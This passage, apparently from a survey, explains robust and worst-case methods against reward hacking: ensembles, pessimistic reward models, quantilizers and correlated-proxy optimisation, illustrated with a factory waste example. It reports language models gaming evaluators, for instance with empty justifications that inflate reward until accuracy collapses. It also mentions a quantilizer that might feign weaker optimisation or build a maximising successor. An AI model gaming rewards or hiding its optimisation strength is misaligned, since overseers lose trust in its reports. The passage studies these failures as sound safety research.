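- When trained for factual accuracy, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error but also made the summaries less informative.

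Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated these failures with an ensemble that averaged its scores. Taking the minimum score might have worked better on lists, since only three of the five members led to that many lists when used alone. But all five led to summaries with fewer numbers, so the minimum would probably have failed there too. Similarly, the river and air hypotheses in the factory example both gave injection a score of 8.

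The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation makes this worse by moving the language model towards answers far from that data.

The model that stands in for the true utility can also share the ensemble's error. The separate language model, which hadn't seen the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble. An experiment judged by a related model may therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is.

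### Larger sets and shared errors in 2025 and 2026

Five reward models are a tiny sample of all the reward functions that fit the data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) searches a much larger set by training a single reward model to be pessimistic. At each step, the program finds the answers that the reward model scores highest. Training then lowers those scores relative to ordinary answers, while a second term penalises the reward model for mispredicting people's preferences. The scores therefore fall mainly where the data are consistent with a lower score.

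With best-of-*n* sampling, this increased the share of summaries of Reddit posts that beat a human-written one from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the pessimistic reward also produced a good language model without any penalty for departing from the original model. Xu and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that best-of-*n* sampling with the pessimistic reward does about as well as it would with any other reward, as long as the dataset covers the answers that the other reward would select. If the best answers are unlike those in the dataset, the proof doesn't show that the method will match them.

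Other methods look for answers on which reward models disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly but on which a group of reward models disagrees unusually strongly, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. But disagreement can't reveal an error that every reward model makes. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

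Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a shared error can't be identified from the scores alone. Suppose five judges each add 20 points to any answer written in a confident tone. Their scores would be exactly the same if confident answers really were 20 points better and the judges were accurate. Taking the minimum doesn't help. If *q* is an answer's true quality, *c* the shared error and *u<sub>j</sub>* judge *j*'s own error, the lowest score is

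min over *j* of (*q* + *c* + *u<sub>j</sub>*) = *q* + *c* + min over *j* of *u<sub>j</sub>*

so *c* remains in full.

Adding more judges that make similar mistakes doesn't help much. If the errors of *J* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their scores reduces the variance only as much as *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges would. In one test, four judges reduced it about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. This estimate may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes can look like errors shared by all four.

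Another experiment compared selecting answers by the minimum of five judges' scores with selecting them by the average. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Selecting by the minimum gave a correct answer to 13 questions, selecting by the average gave 12, and using the best single judge gave 9. Only 44 questions had a correct answer among the 32. The difference between the minimum and the average is well within the margin of error, and the test covered only one task and one weak language model.

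Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a theoretical explanation of when each rule makes sense. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the reward models with low scores but is penalised for doing so. This leads to the smooth minimum described earlier, which becomes the average when the penalty is very large and the strict minimum when there is no penalty. The strict minimum therefore suits a designer who thinks the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, but it ignores every score except the lowest. Hahami and colleagues say this could explain why the minimum sometimes does worse than the average when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

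Their analysis also shows a problem with penalising disagreement. Under the three factory hypotheses, dumping waste in the river scores −10, 10 and 10, with an average of 3.33 and a variance of about 89. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives about −41, far below the lowest of the three scores. Using this approximation to the smooth minimum can therefore make an agent more cautious than the worst case justifies.

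A small amount of reliable evidence may help more than extra judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics by rewarding it when an evaluator model judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, although the evaluator was not given the correct answers. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The language model had learned to write empty justifications, such as claiming that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

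The researchers then combined four evaluators from different families, and accuracy still collapsed. They averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, which is stricter than averaging the probabilities. If three evaluators assign a 99 per cent probability that an answer is correct and the fourth assigns 1 per cent, the plain average is 75 per cent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 31 per cent. Taking the minimum would give 1 per cent, so it might have blocked answers that most but not all of the evaluators accepted.

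Showing the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training questions did work. Accuracy stayed stable when it saw the answers to 10 per cent of the questions, and declined slightly when it saw only 1 per cent. This is encouraging for tasks in which someone can check a few answers. The method wouldn't have helped the factory's designer, who would have checked output, the river and the air but never thought of testing the groundwater.

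Ensembles haven't replaced simpler safeguards in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that the most popular form of regularisation is a penalty for departing from the original model, and that many other techniques have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

### Judges that know less than the agent

In all these experiments, the researchers could measure success because they had better information than the agent had. They wrote the true reward themselves in Lavaland, had the correct answers in mathematics, and, in the work by Coste and colleagues, used a judge with five times as many parameters as the language model it evaluated. None of these tests shows what happens when an agent produces plans that its designers can't evaluate, which is when they would most need the worst-case rule to work.

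The experiments varied the size of the reward models. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every size they tried, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining still disagreed at the largest size. But a larger reward model evaluates outputs more accurately, and testing one doesn't show what would happen with a more capable agent.

In Coste and colleagues' tests, using the minimum reward prevented overoptimisation with best-of-*n* sampling. With reinforcement learning, a stronger form of optimisation, it did so only when combined with a penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also saw the clearest reward hacking with reinforcement learning, which moved the language model much further from its starting point. This suggests that the protection weakens as optimisation becomes stronger, although both studies used small models.

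A formula from Afrin and Shihab seems more reassuring. If an agent picks the best of *K* answers by average score, and errors in that average are no more extreme than a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the expected error in the chosen answer's score is at most *s*√(2 ln *K*), apart from any constant bias. This is about 2.6*s* for 32 answers and only 7.4*s* for a trillion, so extra search alone would make a shared error worse slowly.

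But the formula assumes the errors stay within the same limits as the search continues. Afrin and Shihab extend it to agents that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors stay within those limits after each attempt. They say the formula doesn't cover training in which the language model keeps changing, where this condition can fail. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, for instance, during training the language model learned a new way of writing that most of the evaluators wrongly approved of.

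## Hypothesis sets defined by closeness to known behaviour

A designer can keep an agent away from behaviour that its evaluators misjudge by holding it close to a reference policy, which is behaviour people already know and can tolerate, such as the past decisions of human managers. The designer writes a single proxy for the true utility, and the hypothesis set contains every utility function that agrees well enough with the proxy on the reference policy.

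Defining the set by closeness to known behaviour is the strongest answer to the problem of omissions, because nobody has to list what matters. A utility function that counts groundwater can be in the set even if the designer has never thought about groundwater, as long as its scores for what managers ordinarily do are close enough to the proxy's.

### Choosing at random among the better familiar plans

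Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an early design of this kind, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer instead takes the plans that the reference policy might produce and ranks them by proxy score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the relative odds those plans had under the reference policy.

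No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the reference policy

If the reference policy has an expected cost of 0.1 and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10. It reaches 10 only if the top 1 per cent of plans account for the entire cost. If human traders' plans cause a crash one time in a million, the same quantilizer causes a crash at most one time in ten thousand, even though its proxy measures only money.

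This also limits how often a quantilizer uses the nearest unblocked strategy, the closest substitute for a forbidden plan. However badly the designer worded the patch, the quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as the reference policy to choose that substitute, so it never chooses one that the reference policy never produces.

Suppose the factory's designer uses output + river + air as the proxy, which omits groundwater. Past managers of similar factories did nothing 50 per cent of the time, treated the waste 49 per cent and injected it underground 1 per cent.

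| *q* | Does nothing | Treats | Injects | Average proxy score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the managers) | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.04 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 98% | 2% | 4.08 | 3.68 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 4.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 8.00 | −12.00 |

With *q* at 0.5, the agent does twice as well as the managers despite the omission. With *q* at 0.01, it injects every time, as a maximiser would. The managers' expected groundwater harm is 0.2, so the bound at *q* = 0.01 is 20, which equals the harm from injection.

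A quantilizer is also the best policy under a version of the worst-case rule. Suppose the designer knows only that the true utility is the proxy minus some cost, and that this cost is never negative and averages at most *C* on the reference policy. The hypothesis set contains every utility function that fits this description. For any policy, the worst of these functions puts the whole cost on the plan whose probability has increased by the largest factor relative to the reference policy. If that factor is *m*, the expected cost is *mC*. For a fixed *m*, the agent gets the highest expected proxy score by making the plans with the highest proxy scores *m* times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1, which is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*m*. If a designer can tolerate an expected cost of 10 and knows only that the reference policy's expected cost is at most 0.1, the best policy is therefore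 a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

Best-of-*n* sampling, which Coste and colleagues tested with ensembles, has a similar limit on expected harm. The chosen answer can do no more harm than all *n* answers combined, so its expected harm is at most *n* times that of an answer from the original language model. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit, which may partly explain why it led to more reward hacking in those experiments.

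The limit holds only if the agent quantilizes over whole plans. If it quantilizes three decisions separately with *q* at 0.1, a harmful sequence of decisions can become 1,000 times as likely.

### Setting the caution from a measured error

To choose *q* this way, a designer needs to know the reference cost and the acceptable cost. Gillen points out in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that designers usually know neither. He would set the agent's caution by how well its knowledge of human values has performed on cases it wasn't trained on.

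In the simplest version, the designer knows the proxy's average error on the reference policy. To estimate it, the designer could ask people who have lived with the results of past decisions to score a sample of them, then compare their scores with the proxy's. In the factory the average error is 0.2, because the proxy overrates injection by 20 and the managers inject 1 per cent of the time. At any *q*, the agent's average true score is at least its average proxy score minus 0.2/*q*. This lower bound is 1.84 when *q* is 1, 3.68 when it is 0.5, 2.40 when it is 0.1 and −12 when it is 0.01, so the designer would choose 0.5. They wouldn't need to know which plans the proxy overrates, or why.

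Gillen credits Taylor with an earlier proof that, for this kind of error, the best policy is always a quantilizer. In Gillen's version, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions. Its loss on a plan is the negative logarithm of the probability density the agent gave to the plan's true score, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the average loss for new plans from the reference policy. One way to get such a limit is to test the agent on held-back labelled examples.

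The quantilizer argument then applies to the loss, after adding a constant to keep it from being negative. If no plan becomes more than *m* times as likely as under the reference policy, the average loss grows by a factor of at most *m*. The hypothesis set contains every utility function that keeps the loss within this limit, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the worst of them. The set therefore grows as the agent moves away from the reference policy and shrinks as its information improves. In Gillen's toy simulations, the best policy was often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoided the highest-scoring plans because their estimates were too noisy.

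Generalisation bounds can be very loose. Gillen mentions a theoretical bound of about 16 per cent on the error of a program for recognising handwritten digits whose actual error was about 1.8 per cent. A designer who relied on a bound like that would make the agent much more cautious than necessary. Gillen also expects designers to be tempted to bypass the limit, because it restricts what the agent can do until they have very reliable knowledge of values.

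It is less clear how to build such an agent. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Gillen suggests training a language model with a reward for plans above a threshold and a penalty for departing from the reference policy. He concedes that this needs a fast way to estimate the worst-case value of each plan, which he doesn't have. The trained model might also pretend to optimise less strongly than it does. Even a genuine quantilizer might build a successor that maximises, so he would add a separate penalty for gaining unusual amounts of power.

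A commenter under his post argues that almost any reasonable penalty for departing from a reference policy is equivalent to optimising for the worst case over some set of hypotheses. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which set to guard against. In the table, a function's shortfall is how much lower it scores a plan than the proxy does.

| Limit or penalty on departures | Functions the agent guards against |
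|---|---|
| Cap on how much likelier any plan can become, as in a quantilizer | Those whose shortfall is never negative and has a limited average on the reference policy |
| Relative entropy, the usual penalty for language models | Those for which the average of e^(shortfall) is limited |
| Square root of the chi-squared divergence | Those whose shortfall averages zero and has a limited variance |

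### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a set related to the one in the last row and assumes that the true reward has a known correlation *r* with the proxy on the reference policy.

They first rescale the proxy so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy. Their hypothesis set contains every reward function that, on the reference policy, has a correlation of *r* with the proxy and a fixed average and standard deviation. These fixed values affect only the zero point and the units, so they can also be 0 and 1. This deals with the problem of arbitrary units, because all the hypotheses vary by the same amount on familiar behaviour.

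Every function in the set can then be written as

*r* × *R* + √(1 − *r*²) × *S*

where *R* is the rescaled proxy and *S* is any function that has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with *R* on the reference policy. An adversary looking for the worst function can change only *S*.

For each combination of a situation and an action, let *L* be how often the agent's policy produces it, divided by how often the reference policy does. Let *P* be the average of *R* under the agent's policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (*L* − 1)² on the reference policy. It is zero if the agent copies the reference policy exactly, and it grows quickly if the agent often does something that is rare there. The adversary does the most damage by making *S* low wherever the agent goes unusually often, apart from the part of this pattern that the proxy itself explains. The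 worst reward function is

*rR* − √(1 − *r*²) × (*L* − 1 − *PR*) / √(χ² − *P*²)

and its average under the agent's policy is

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²)

The agent chooses the policy that maximises this number. Liu, Sun and Zheng prove that the agent earns at least this much more true reward than the reference policy if the true reward is in the set and the agent never does anything that the reference policy never does. The proof is the same as for the earlier floor. An agent that copies the reference policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so the reference policy replaces the status quo as the baseline.

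Suppose the agent's policy has an average proxy reward *P* of 1 and a chi-squared divergence χ² of 2, so that √(χ² − *P*²) is 1. If *r* is 0.6, the guaranteed gain is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the agent would do better to copy the reference policy. If *r* is 0.8, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It is zero when *r* is about 0.71.

In the factory, the correlation between the proxy and the true utility across the managers' decisions is 0.62. The gains below are relative to the managers, in standard deviations of the true utility across their decisions (one standard deviation is 2.43 in the original units).

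| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the managers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always treat | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Always inject | 2.87 | 99 | −5.70 | −5.70 |
| Treat 96%, inject 4% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The rule rejects constant injection even though nobody mentioned groundwater. But the policy with the highest guaranteed gain, shown in the last row, still injects four times as often as the managers did. The set also contains a function that scores injection very highly and treatment only modestly, so the agent hedges between that function and the true one.

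### What happens where the reference policy never goes

The average, standard deviation and correlation that define the set depend only on what the reference policy does, so they place no limit on the reward for actions it never takes. For any such action, the set contains functions that make the reward arbitrarily low. The worst case for a policy with even a tiny chance of taking that action therefore has no lower limit, and the strict rule forbids that policy.

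The rule permits rare actions but penalises them heavily. If the agent always follows a plan that the reference policy follows one time in a million, the chi-squared divergence is about a million. With *r* at 0.8, the plan's proxy reward would then have to be about 600 standard deviations above the reference average to guarantee any gain.

The method is a refinement of an earlier one by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, which introduced the idea of a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a reference policy. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises the average proxy reward minus

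σ × √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation on the reference policy. This also discourages departures, and more strongly when the correlation is weak. But it applies a penalty to one fixed proxy instead of finding the exact worst case over the set.

If the proxy is rescaled, dividing ORPO's objective by *r* also gives a lower limit on the true gain, and this limit can be close to the exact worst case. In the earlier example with *P* = 1 and χ² = 2, it is −0.22 when *r* is 0.6 and +0.19 when *r* is 0.8, compared with exact values of −0.2 and +0.2. But when the agent's departures from the reference policy follow the proxy closely, ORPO's limit can be as little as about half the exact one, because ORPO penalises those departures too.

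### Tests in five simulated tasks

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their worst-case method with ORPO in five tasks where the proxy and the true reward differ. Both methods used only the proxy during training.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy | True reward | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: self-driving cars merge onto a highway | Imitation of a standard model of human driving | Speed, acceleration and distance between cars | Commute time replaces speed | 0.3 |
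| Pandemic: choose the level of lockdown | Imitation of realistic and hand-written policies | Infections, strictness and smooth changes | Adds political cost | 0.7 |
| Glucose: give insulin to a patient with diabetes | Imitation of a standard controller | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk | 0.9 |
| Tomato: water plants on a grid | An existing policy with 10% random actions | Watered plants, plus a large bonus at a sprinkler | Watered plants | 0.4 |
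| Language model: answer requests | A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters | A reward model with 70 million parameters | A reward model with 8 billion parameters | 0.4 |

Both methods need to estimate *L*, the ratio between how often the agent and the reference policy do the same thing. In most of the tasks, they train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's, and calculate the ratio from its output. The original ORPO program trained this network so little that it hardly improved in the traffic task. The researchers therefore also tested ORPO with a properly trained network. In the results below, the reference policy scores zero on every measure.

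| Task | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO, better estimates | Worst case: new method | True: ORPO | True: ORPO, better estimates | True: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | 16.91 | 10.26 | 12.70 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −1.04 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Tomato | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | 6.28 | 4.00 | 4.56 |
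| Language model | −1.84 | not tested | −0.10 | 8.30 | not tested | 5.38 |

The new method had a much better worst case than the original ORPO in four tasks and a slightly better one in the tomato task, as one would expect from a method that optimises the worst case. ORPO did better on the true reward in the traffic, tomato and language model tasks, but its designers chose its settings by looking at the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. Even with this advantage, ORPO earned less true reward than the reference policy in the pandemic task, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

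All the worst-case scores are negative, including the new method's. A policy that copied the reference would have scored zero, so the training didn't find the policy with the best worst-case score. The theorem therefore didn't guarantee that any of these policies would improve on the reference, although all those trained with the new method did.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also tested a variant in which the designer lists some features, and the hypothesis set contains only weighted sums of them with no negative weights. This prevents the adversary from choosing bizarre reward functions, and the weights it chooses show which features a policy neglects. When the listed features were those in the proxy, the variant's worst-case scores were +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task, so it guaranteed a gain over the reference policy. The general method scored −0.06 and −1.11 on the same measure.

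But when the researchers calculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, the variant's scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, while the general method's stayed the same. In the pandemic task, the adversary put a weight of 0.97 on political cost, which the proxy had left out, so listing features had brought the omission problem back. The variant still did better than the general method in that task, so even an incomplete list of features can be useful.

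In the language model task, the researchers also tried averaging the scores of an ensemble of five reward models. The policy trained on this average reached the highest proxy score, but its true reward was only 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 for the new method and 16.51 for ORPO. All five reward models came from the same pretrained model, and the researchers didn't test taking the minimum score, so this result is weak evidence about more varied ensembles or stricter ways of combining scores.

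### Rare behaviour and the choice of correlation

The worst-case scores leave out anything that the reference policy apparently never does, because including it would make them arbitrarily low. In the traffic task, ORPO spent about 0.04 per cent of its time on such behaviour and the new method spent none that the researchers could detect. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network found no such behaviour under any method. Liu, Sun and Zheng say the network may have missed it, either because it had too little training or because it can't recognise rare events.

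In the tomato task, which is simple enough to count actions directly, the new method spent about 0.001 per cent of its time on actions that didn't appear in a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, compared with 0.003 per cent for ORPO with better estimates. This difference could reverse the two methods' order in the worst-case results, but only if an unfamiliar action can have a reward below about −13,500. The comparison therefore depends on how low that reward could be, which the new method was supposed to avoid having to specify.

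The guarantee also depends on the correlation *r*, which the designer doesn't know. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 in each task and picked the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. This method is questionable because, when a policy's proxy reward is above the reference average, assuming a higher *r* raises its guaranteed gain without changing its behaviour. The designer may therefore trust the proxy too much, just as comparing guaranteed scores favoured incomplete hypothesis sets.

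The procedure worked better in these experiments than that suggests. The researchers report the true reward for all nine values of *r* in every task except the language model. Only 13 of the 36 resulting policies beat the reference policy, but all four that the researchers selected were among them. The choice of *r* mattered most in the traffic task, where only 0.3 and 0.4 led to an improvement. With *r* at 0.1, the true reward fell from −1,004 to −1,428, even though low values are meant to keep the agent close to the reference policy and so should have been safe. This again suggests that the training was not finding the policies that the theory recommends.

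They suggest two better ways to handle *r*. A designer could obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's actions, calculate a confidence interval for the correlation, and use its lower end as *r*. Or the agent could look for a policy that performs nearly as well as the best available one, whichever value of *r* is correct.

The first method can fail when the proxy's errors are rare. Suppose the factory's designer has people evaluate 100 of the managers' decisions. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is an injection. In that case the proxy matches the true utility perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation *r* is 1 and the usual formula for a confidence interval shows no uncertainty. If the agent has a longer record of the managers' decisions that includes some injections, it doesn't treat injection as unfamiliar. The penalty disappears when *r* is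 1, so the agent injects every time.

### Good plans that nobody has tried

In the factory example, the managers already treated waste. Suppose instead that they had only ever done nothing or dumped the waste in the river, and the agent is the first to think of treating it. A quantilizer will never treat the waste, whatever *q* is. The correlation method won't either, because some function in its set gives treatment an extremely low score. Both methods also reject injection, but they can't distinguish that bad new plan from the good one, treatment.

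An agent that searches for missing hypotheses needs a standard of plausibility to decide which objections to a new plan to take seriously. Defining the hypothesis set by closeness to known behaviour removes this need, because it treats every objection to an untried plan as plausible. Gillen acknowledges that a generalisation bound provides little information about situations that never occur in the training data. For those situations, the agent would need some prior knowledge of how similar they are to familiar ones.

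Limiting novelty also limits ability. Gillen says that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 and human behaviour as its reference is about as intelligent as one person in a thousand, though he warns against trusting this rough guide too far. That could be enough to run an experiment or solve a mathematical problem, but it wouldn't be enough for a task that no one in the reference group could do even by luck.

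Staying close to known behaviour also preserves its faults. If the managers had injected the waste half the time, the reference policy would have an expected groundwater harm of 10, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would inject every time. This would satisfy the bound, which allows an expected harm of 20.

Designers could widen the reference policy gradually by treating a small amount of waste under supervision, checking the results and adding treatment to the known behaviour. But this relies on people noticing any harm during the trial. If designers used each quantilizer's behaviour as the reference for the next without checking, three rounds with *q* at 0.1 could make a harmful plan 1,000 times as common as at the start.

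A list of features would let the agent evaluate untried plans. If it knew that only output, river harm and air harm mattered, it could work out that treatment was a good plan without anyone having tried it. It would also conclude that injection was better.

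## How much value the worst-case rule gives up

If the designer added hypotheses that count groundwater, the agent would stop injecting the waste, whether or not anyone had tried that method before. But each new hypothesis can rule out good plans. A designer who keeps adding hypotheses to be sure of coverage may end up with an agent that finds no plan acceptable.

### Why a larger set can only lower the guarantee

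Suppose *V′* contains every hypothesis in *V* and at least one more. Let *ℓ*(π) be the lowest expected utility that any hypothesis in *V* gives to a policy π, and *ℓ′*(π) the lowest across *V′*. Since *V′* includes all of *V*, *ℓ′*(π) is never higher than *ℓ*(π). If the agent chooses π′ with the larger set, its guarantees *g* and *g′* with the two sets satisfy

*g′* = *ℓ′*(π′) ≤ *ℓ*(π′) ≤ *g*

The last step holds because *g* is the highest value of *ℓ* that any policy achieves. Adding a hypothesis therefore lowers the guarantee or leaves it unchanged, but the status quo baseline keeps it from falling below zero.

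In the table, the factory's designer starts with output alone and adds hypotheses without removing any.

| Hypothesis set | Number of hypotheses | Chosen plan | Guaranteed score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 1 | A: dump waste in the river | 10 | −10 |
| Output, with or without river harm | 2 | B: burn it | 9 | −11 |
| Output with every combination of river and air harm | 4 | C: inject it underground | 8 | −12 |
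| Output with every combination of all three harms | 8 | D: treat it | 4 | 4 |
| The same eight, plus one that penalises energy use | 9 | N: do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The guaranteed score falls in every row, but the true utility rises from −12 to 4 when the set achieves coverage. Hypotheses added after that can only make the agent more cautious. The ninth hypothesis subtracts 5 from the true utility for each unit of energy used. Treatment uses one unit, so it scores −1, and dumping, burning and injecting all score −10 or less. Randomising between plans doesn't help because none scores above zero under this hypothesis, so the agent does nothing.

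If the ninth hypothesis has probability *p*, treatment has an expected utility of 4(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 4 − 5*p*, which is better than doing nothing whenever *p* is below 0.8. If *p* is 1 per cent, the agent gives up 3.95 in expected utility because of a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. Its choice also changes abruptly, from treating all the waste when the energy penalty is 3.9 to treating none when it is 4.1.

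The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, explains where the figure of 0.8 comes from. If there are finitely many plans and hypotheses, and the agent can randomise, the best score it can guarantee equals the highest average score it can get under the least favourable weights on the hypotheses. The guarantee is therefore zero exactly when some set of weights makes doing nothing at least as good as every other plan. In the factory, any weight of 0.8 or more on the energy hypothesis does this, so the agent acts as if it were at least 80 per cent sure that energy matters, whatever the evidence.

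In the extreme case, the set contains both *v* and −*v*. A policy that scores 3 under one scores −3 under the other, so the highest score the agent can guarantee is zero, however many good plans it knows. Two hypotheses that disagree about only one thing are less restrictive. When residents disagreed about the river's temperature, both hypotheses counted output, so the agent could still produce things as long as it left the temperature alone.

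Even with *v* and −*v* in the set, the agent may not stay idle. A coin toss that raises *v* by 100 on heads and lowers it by 100 on tails has an expected score of zero under both hypotheses, which ties with doing nothing. A designer who wants the agent to stay idle has to break ties in favour of doing nothing or use the pointwise minimum, which gives the coin toss a score of −100.

### Armstrong's comparison of the minimum and the average

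Armstrong argues that a carefully built Bayesian mixture is better than taking the minimum. He assumes that the AI knows every variable that might matter but not which ones do, and he sorts them into three classes. In the table, *N* is the number of variables in a class and *n* is the number that matter.

| Class of variable | Effect on utility if it matters | How the average treats it | How the minimum treats it |
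|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly valuable | Each unit adds the same amount | Counts every variable at *n*/*N* of its full value | Counts only the *n* lowest variables |
| Possibly essential, such as the existence of conscious minds | If it falls to zero, all the value from the first class disappears | Losing one costs *n*/*N* of that value | Losing any one costs all of that value |
| Possibly disastrous, such as suffering | Subtracts e^(−*v*), which grows very quickly as *v* becomes negative | Subtracts *n*/*N* of that cost | Subtracts the full cost |

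Suppose five of ten possibly valuable variables matter, and all ten are at zero. If the agent raises one to 100, the average rises by 50. The minimum doesn't change, because the five lowest variables are still at zero. Armstrong thinks this is a clear fault, since he defined this class as things people are willing to trade off against each other.

For disasters, he finds little difference between the worst-case rule and averaging. If one variable in a thousand matters, averaging gives its penalty a thousandth of the weight. But the penalty grows exponentially as the variable falls, so the average reaches any given penalty after the variable has fallen only about seven units further than under the worst-case rule.

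The rules differ most on essential variables. Armstrong imagines 10^24 candidate variables, only one of which is essential. An agent that maximises the average could sacrifice a million of them for a modest gain, with a 10^−18 chance of losing the essential one. An agent that maximises the minimum treats every candidate as essential and won't sacrifice even one for any gain.

He also describes a case in which the minimum makes an agent reckless. If a possibly essential variable has already fallen below zero, the minimum counts the valuable variables as worthless. The agent will then give up almost all their value for any chance, however small, of restoring the lost variable.

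Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, one of which is essential, and one candidate has fallen below zero. The valuable variables add up to 1,000,000. The last column of the table measures each hypothesis from the status quo, as the worst-case rule does.

| Plan | Average | Minimum | Minimum relative to the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 999,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the lost variable at a cost of 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 | −1 |
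| Reduce the total to 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of restoring it | about 1 | 0.000001 | −999,999 |

Without a baseline, the minimum ranks the desperate plan above doing nothing, as Armstrong says. The baseline prevents this, because the plan loses 999,999 under every hypothesis in which the lost variable never mattered. But the baseline also rules out small sacrifices that would protect against a larger loss, such as the small repair, which loses one unit under those same hypotheses and is worth 999 on average.

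### Whether a better average can always replace the minimum

Armstrong's general conclusion, which he says he hasn't fully proved, is that anyone who can explain why the minimum avoids a certain problem can also estimate how bad that problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it. They can then include these estimates in the average and still trade the problem off against other gains. He admits that he built his average with some care and then just took the minimum of the same functions. A designer could put as much work into a better minimum, but Armstrong expects the result to look a lot like a good average.

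The minimax theorem partly supports him, because it implies that for some weights the worst-case policy is one of the best on average. But those weights depend on the plans available. Suppose the designer gives the energy hypothesis a weight of 0.81, so that an averaging agent also does nothing. The agent then finds a plan that has an output of 50, uses 12 units of energy and does no other harm. The plan scores −10 under the energy hypothesis and 50 under the others, for an average of 0.19 × 50 − 0.81 × 10 = 1.4. The averaging agent adopts it, while the worst-case agent still does nothing. To copy the worst-case rule with fixed weights, the designer would have to know the agent's options in advance.

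Armstrong doesn't want to copy the minimum, so his proposal depends on whether the designer can find weights that are good in their own right. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski accepts that maximising the average is the best choice if the true utility was drawn at random from the distribution, or if the distribution exactly matches the designer's beliefs. But he expects any distribution that someone actually programs to meet neither condition, so it has to be "good enough", and he doubts that anyone has said what this requires. Even if the designer spreads the weight widely so that no plausible hypothesis gets too little, a hypothesis with less than half the weight may still get no protection.

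Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes how optimisation magnifies errors in an agent's value estimates. Suppose five actions are each worth 10, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest of the ten estimates will belong to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. A Bayesian agent that knows how noisy each estimate is can lower its estimates for the second group. But if it is wrong about the noise, a search through many actions will tend to find those where that mistake matters most.

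According to Armstrong's analysis of his own average, a designer who gets the number of important variables wrong changes its terms by a constant factor, which Armstrong thinks usually has a small effect. But if the designer leaves an essential variable out of the essential class, the agent may sacrifice it and destroy all the value. The designer can therefore be vague about the weights but has to know how each variable might matter.

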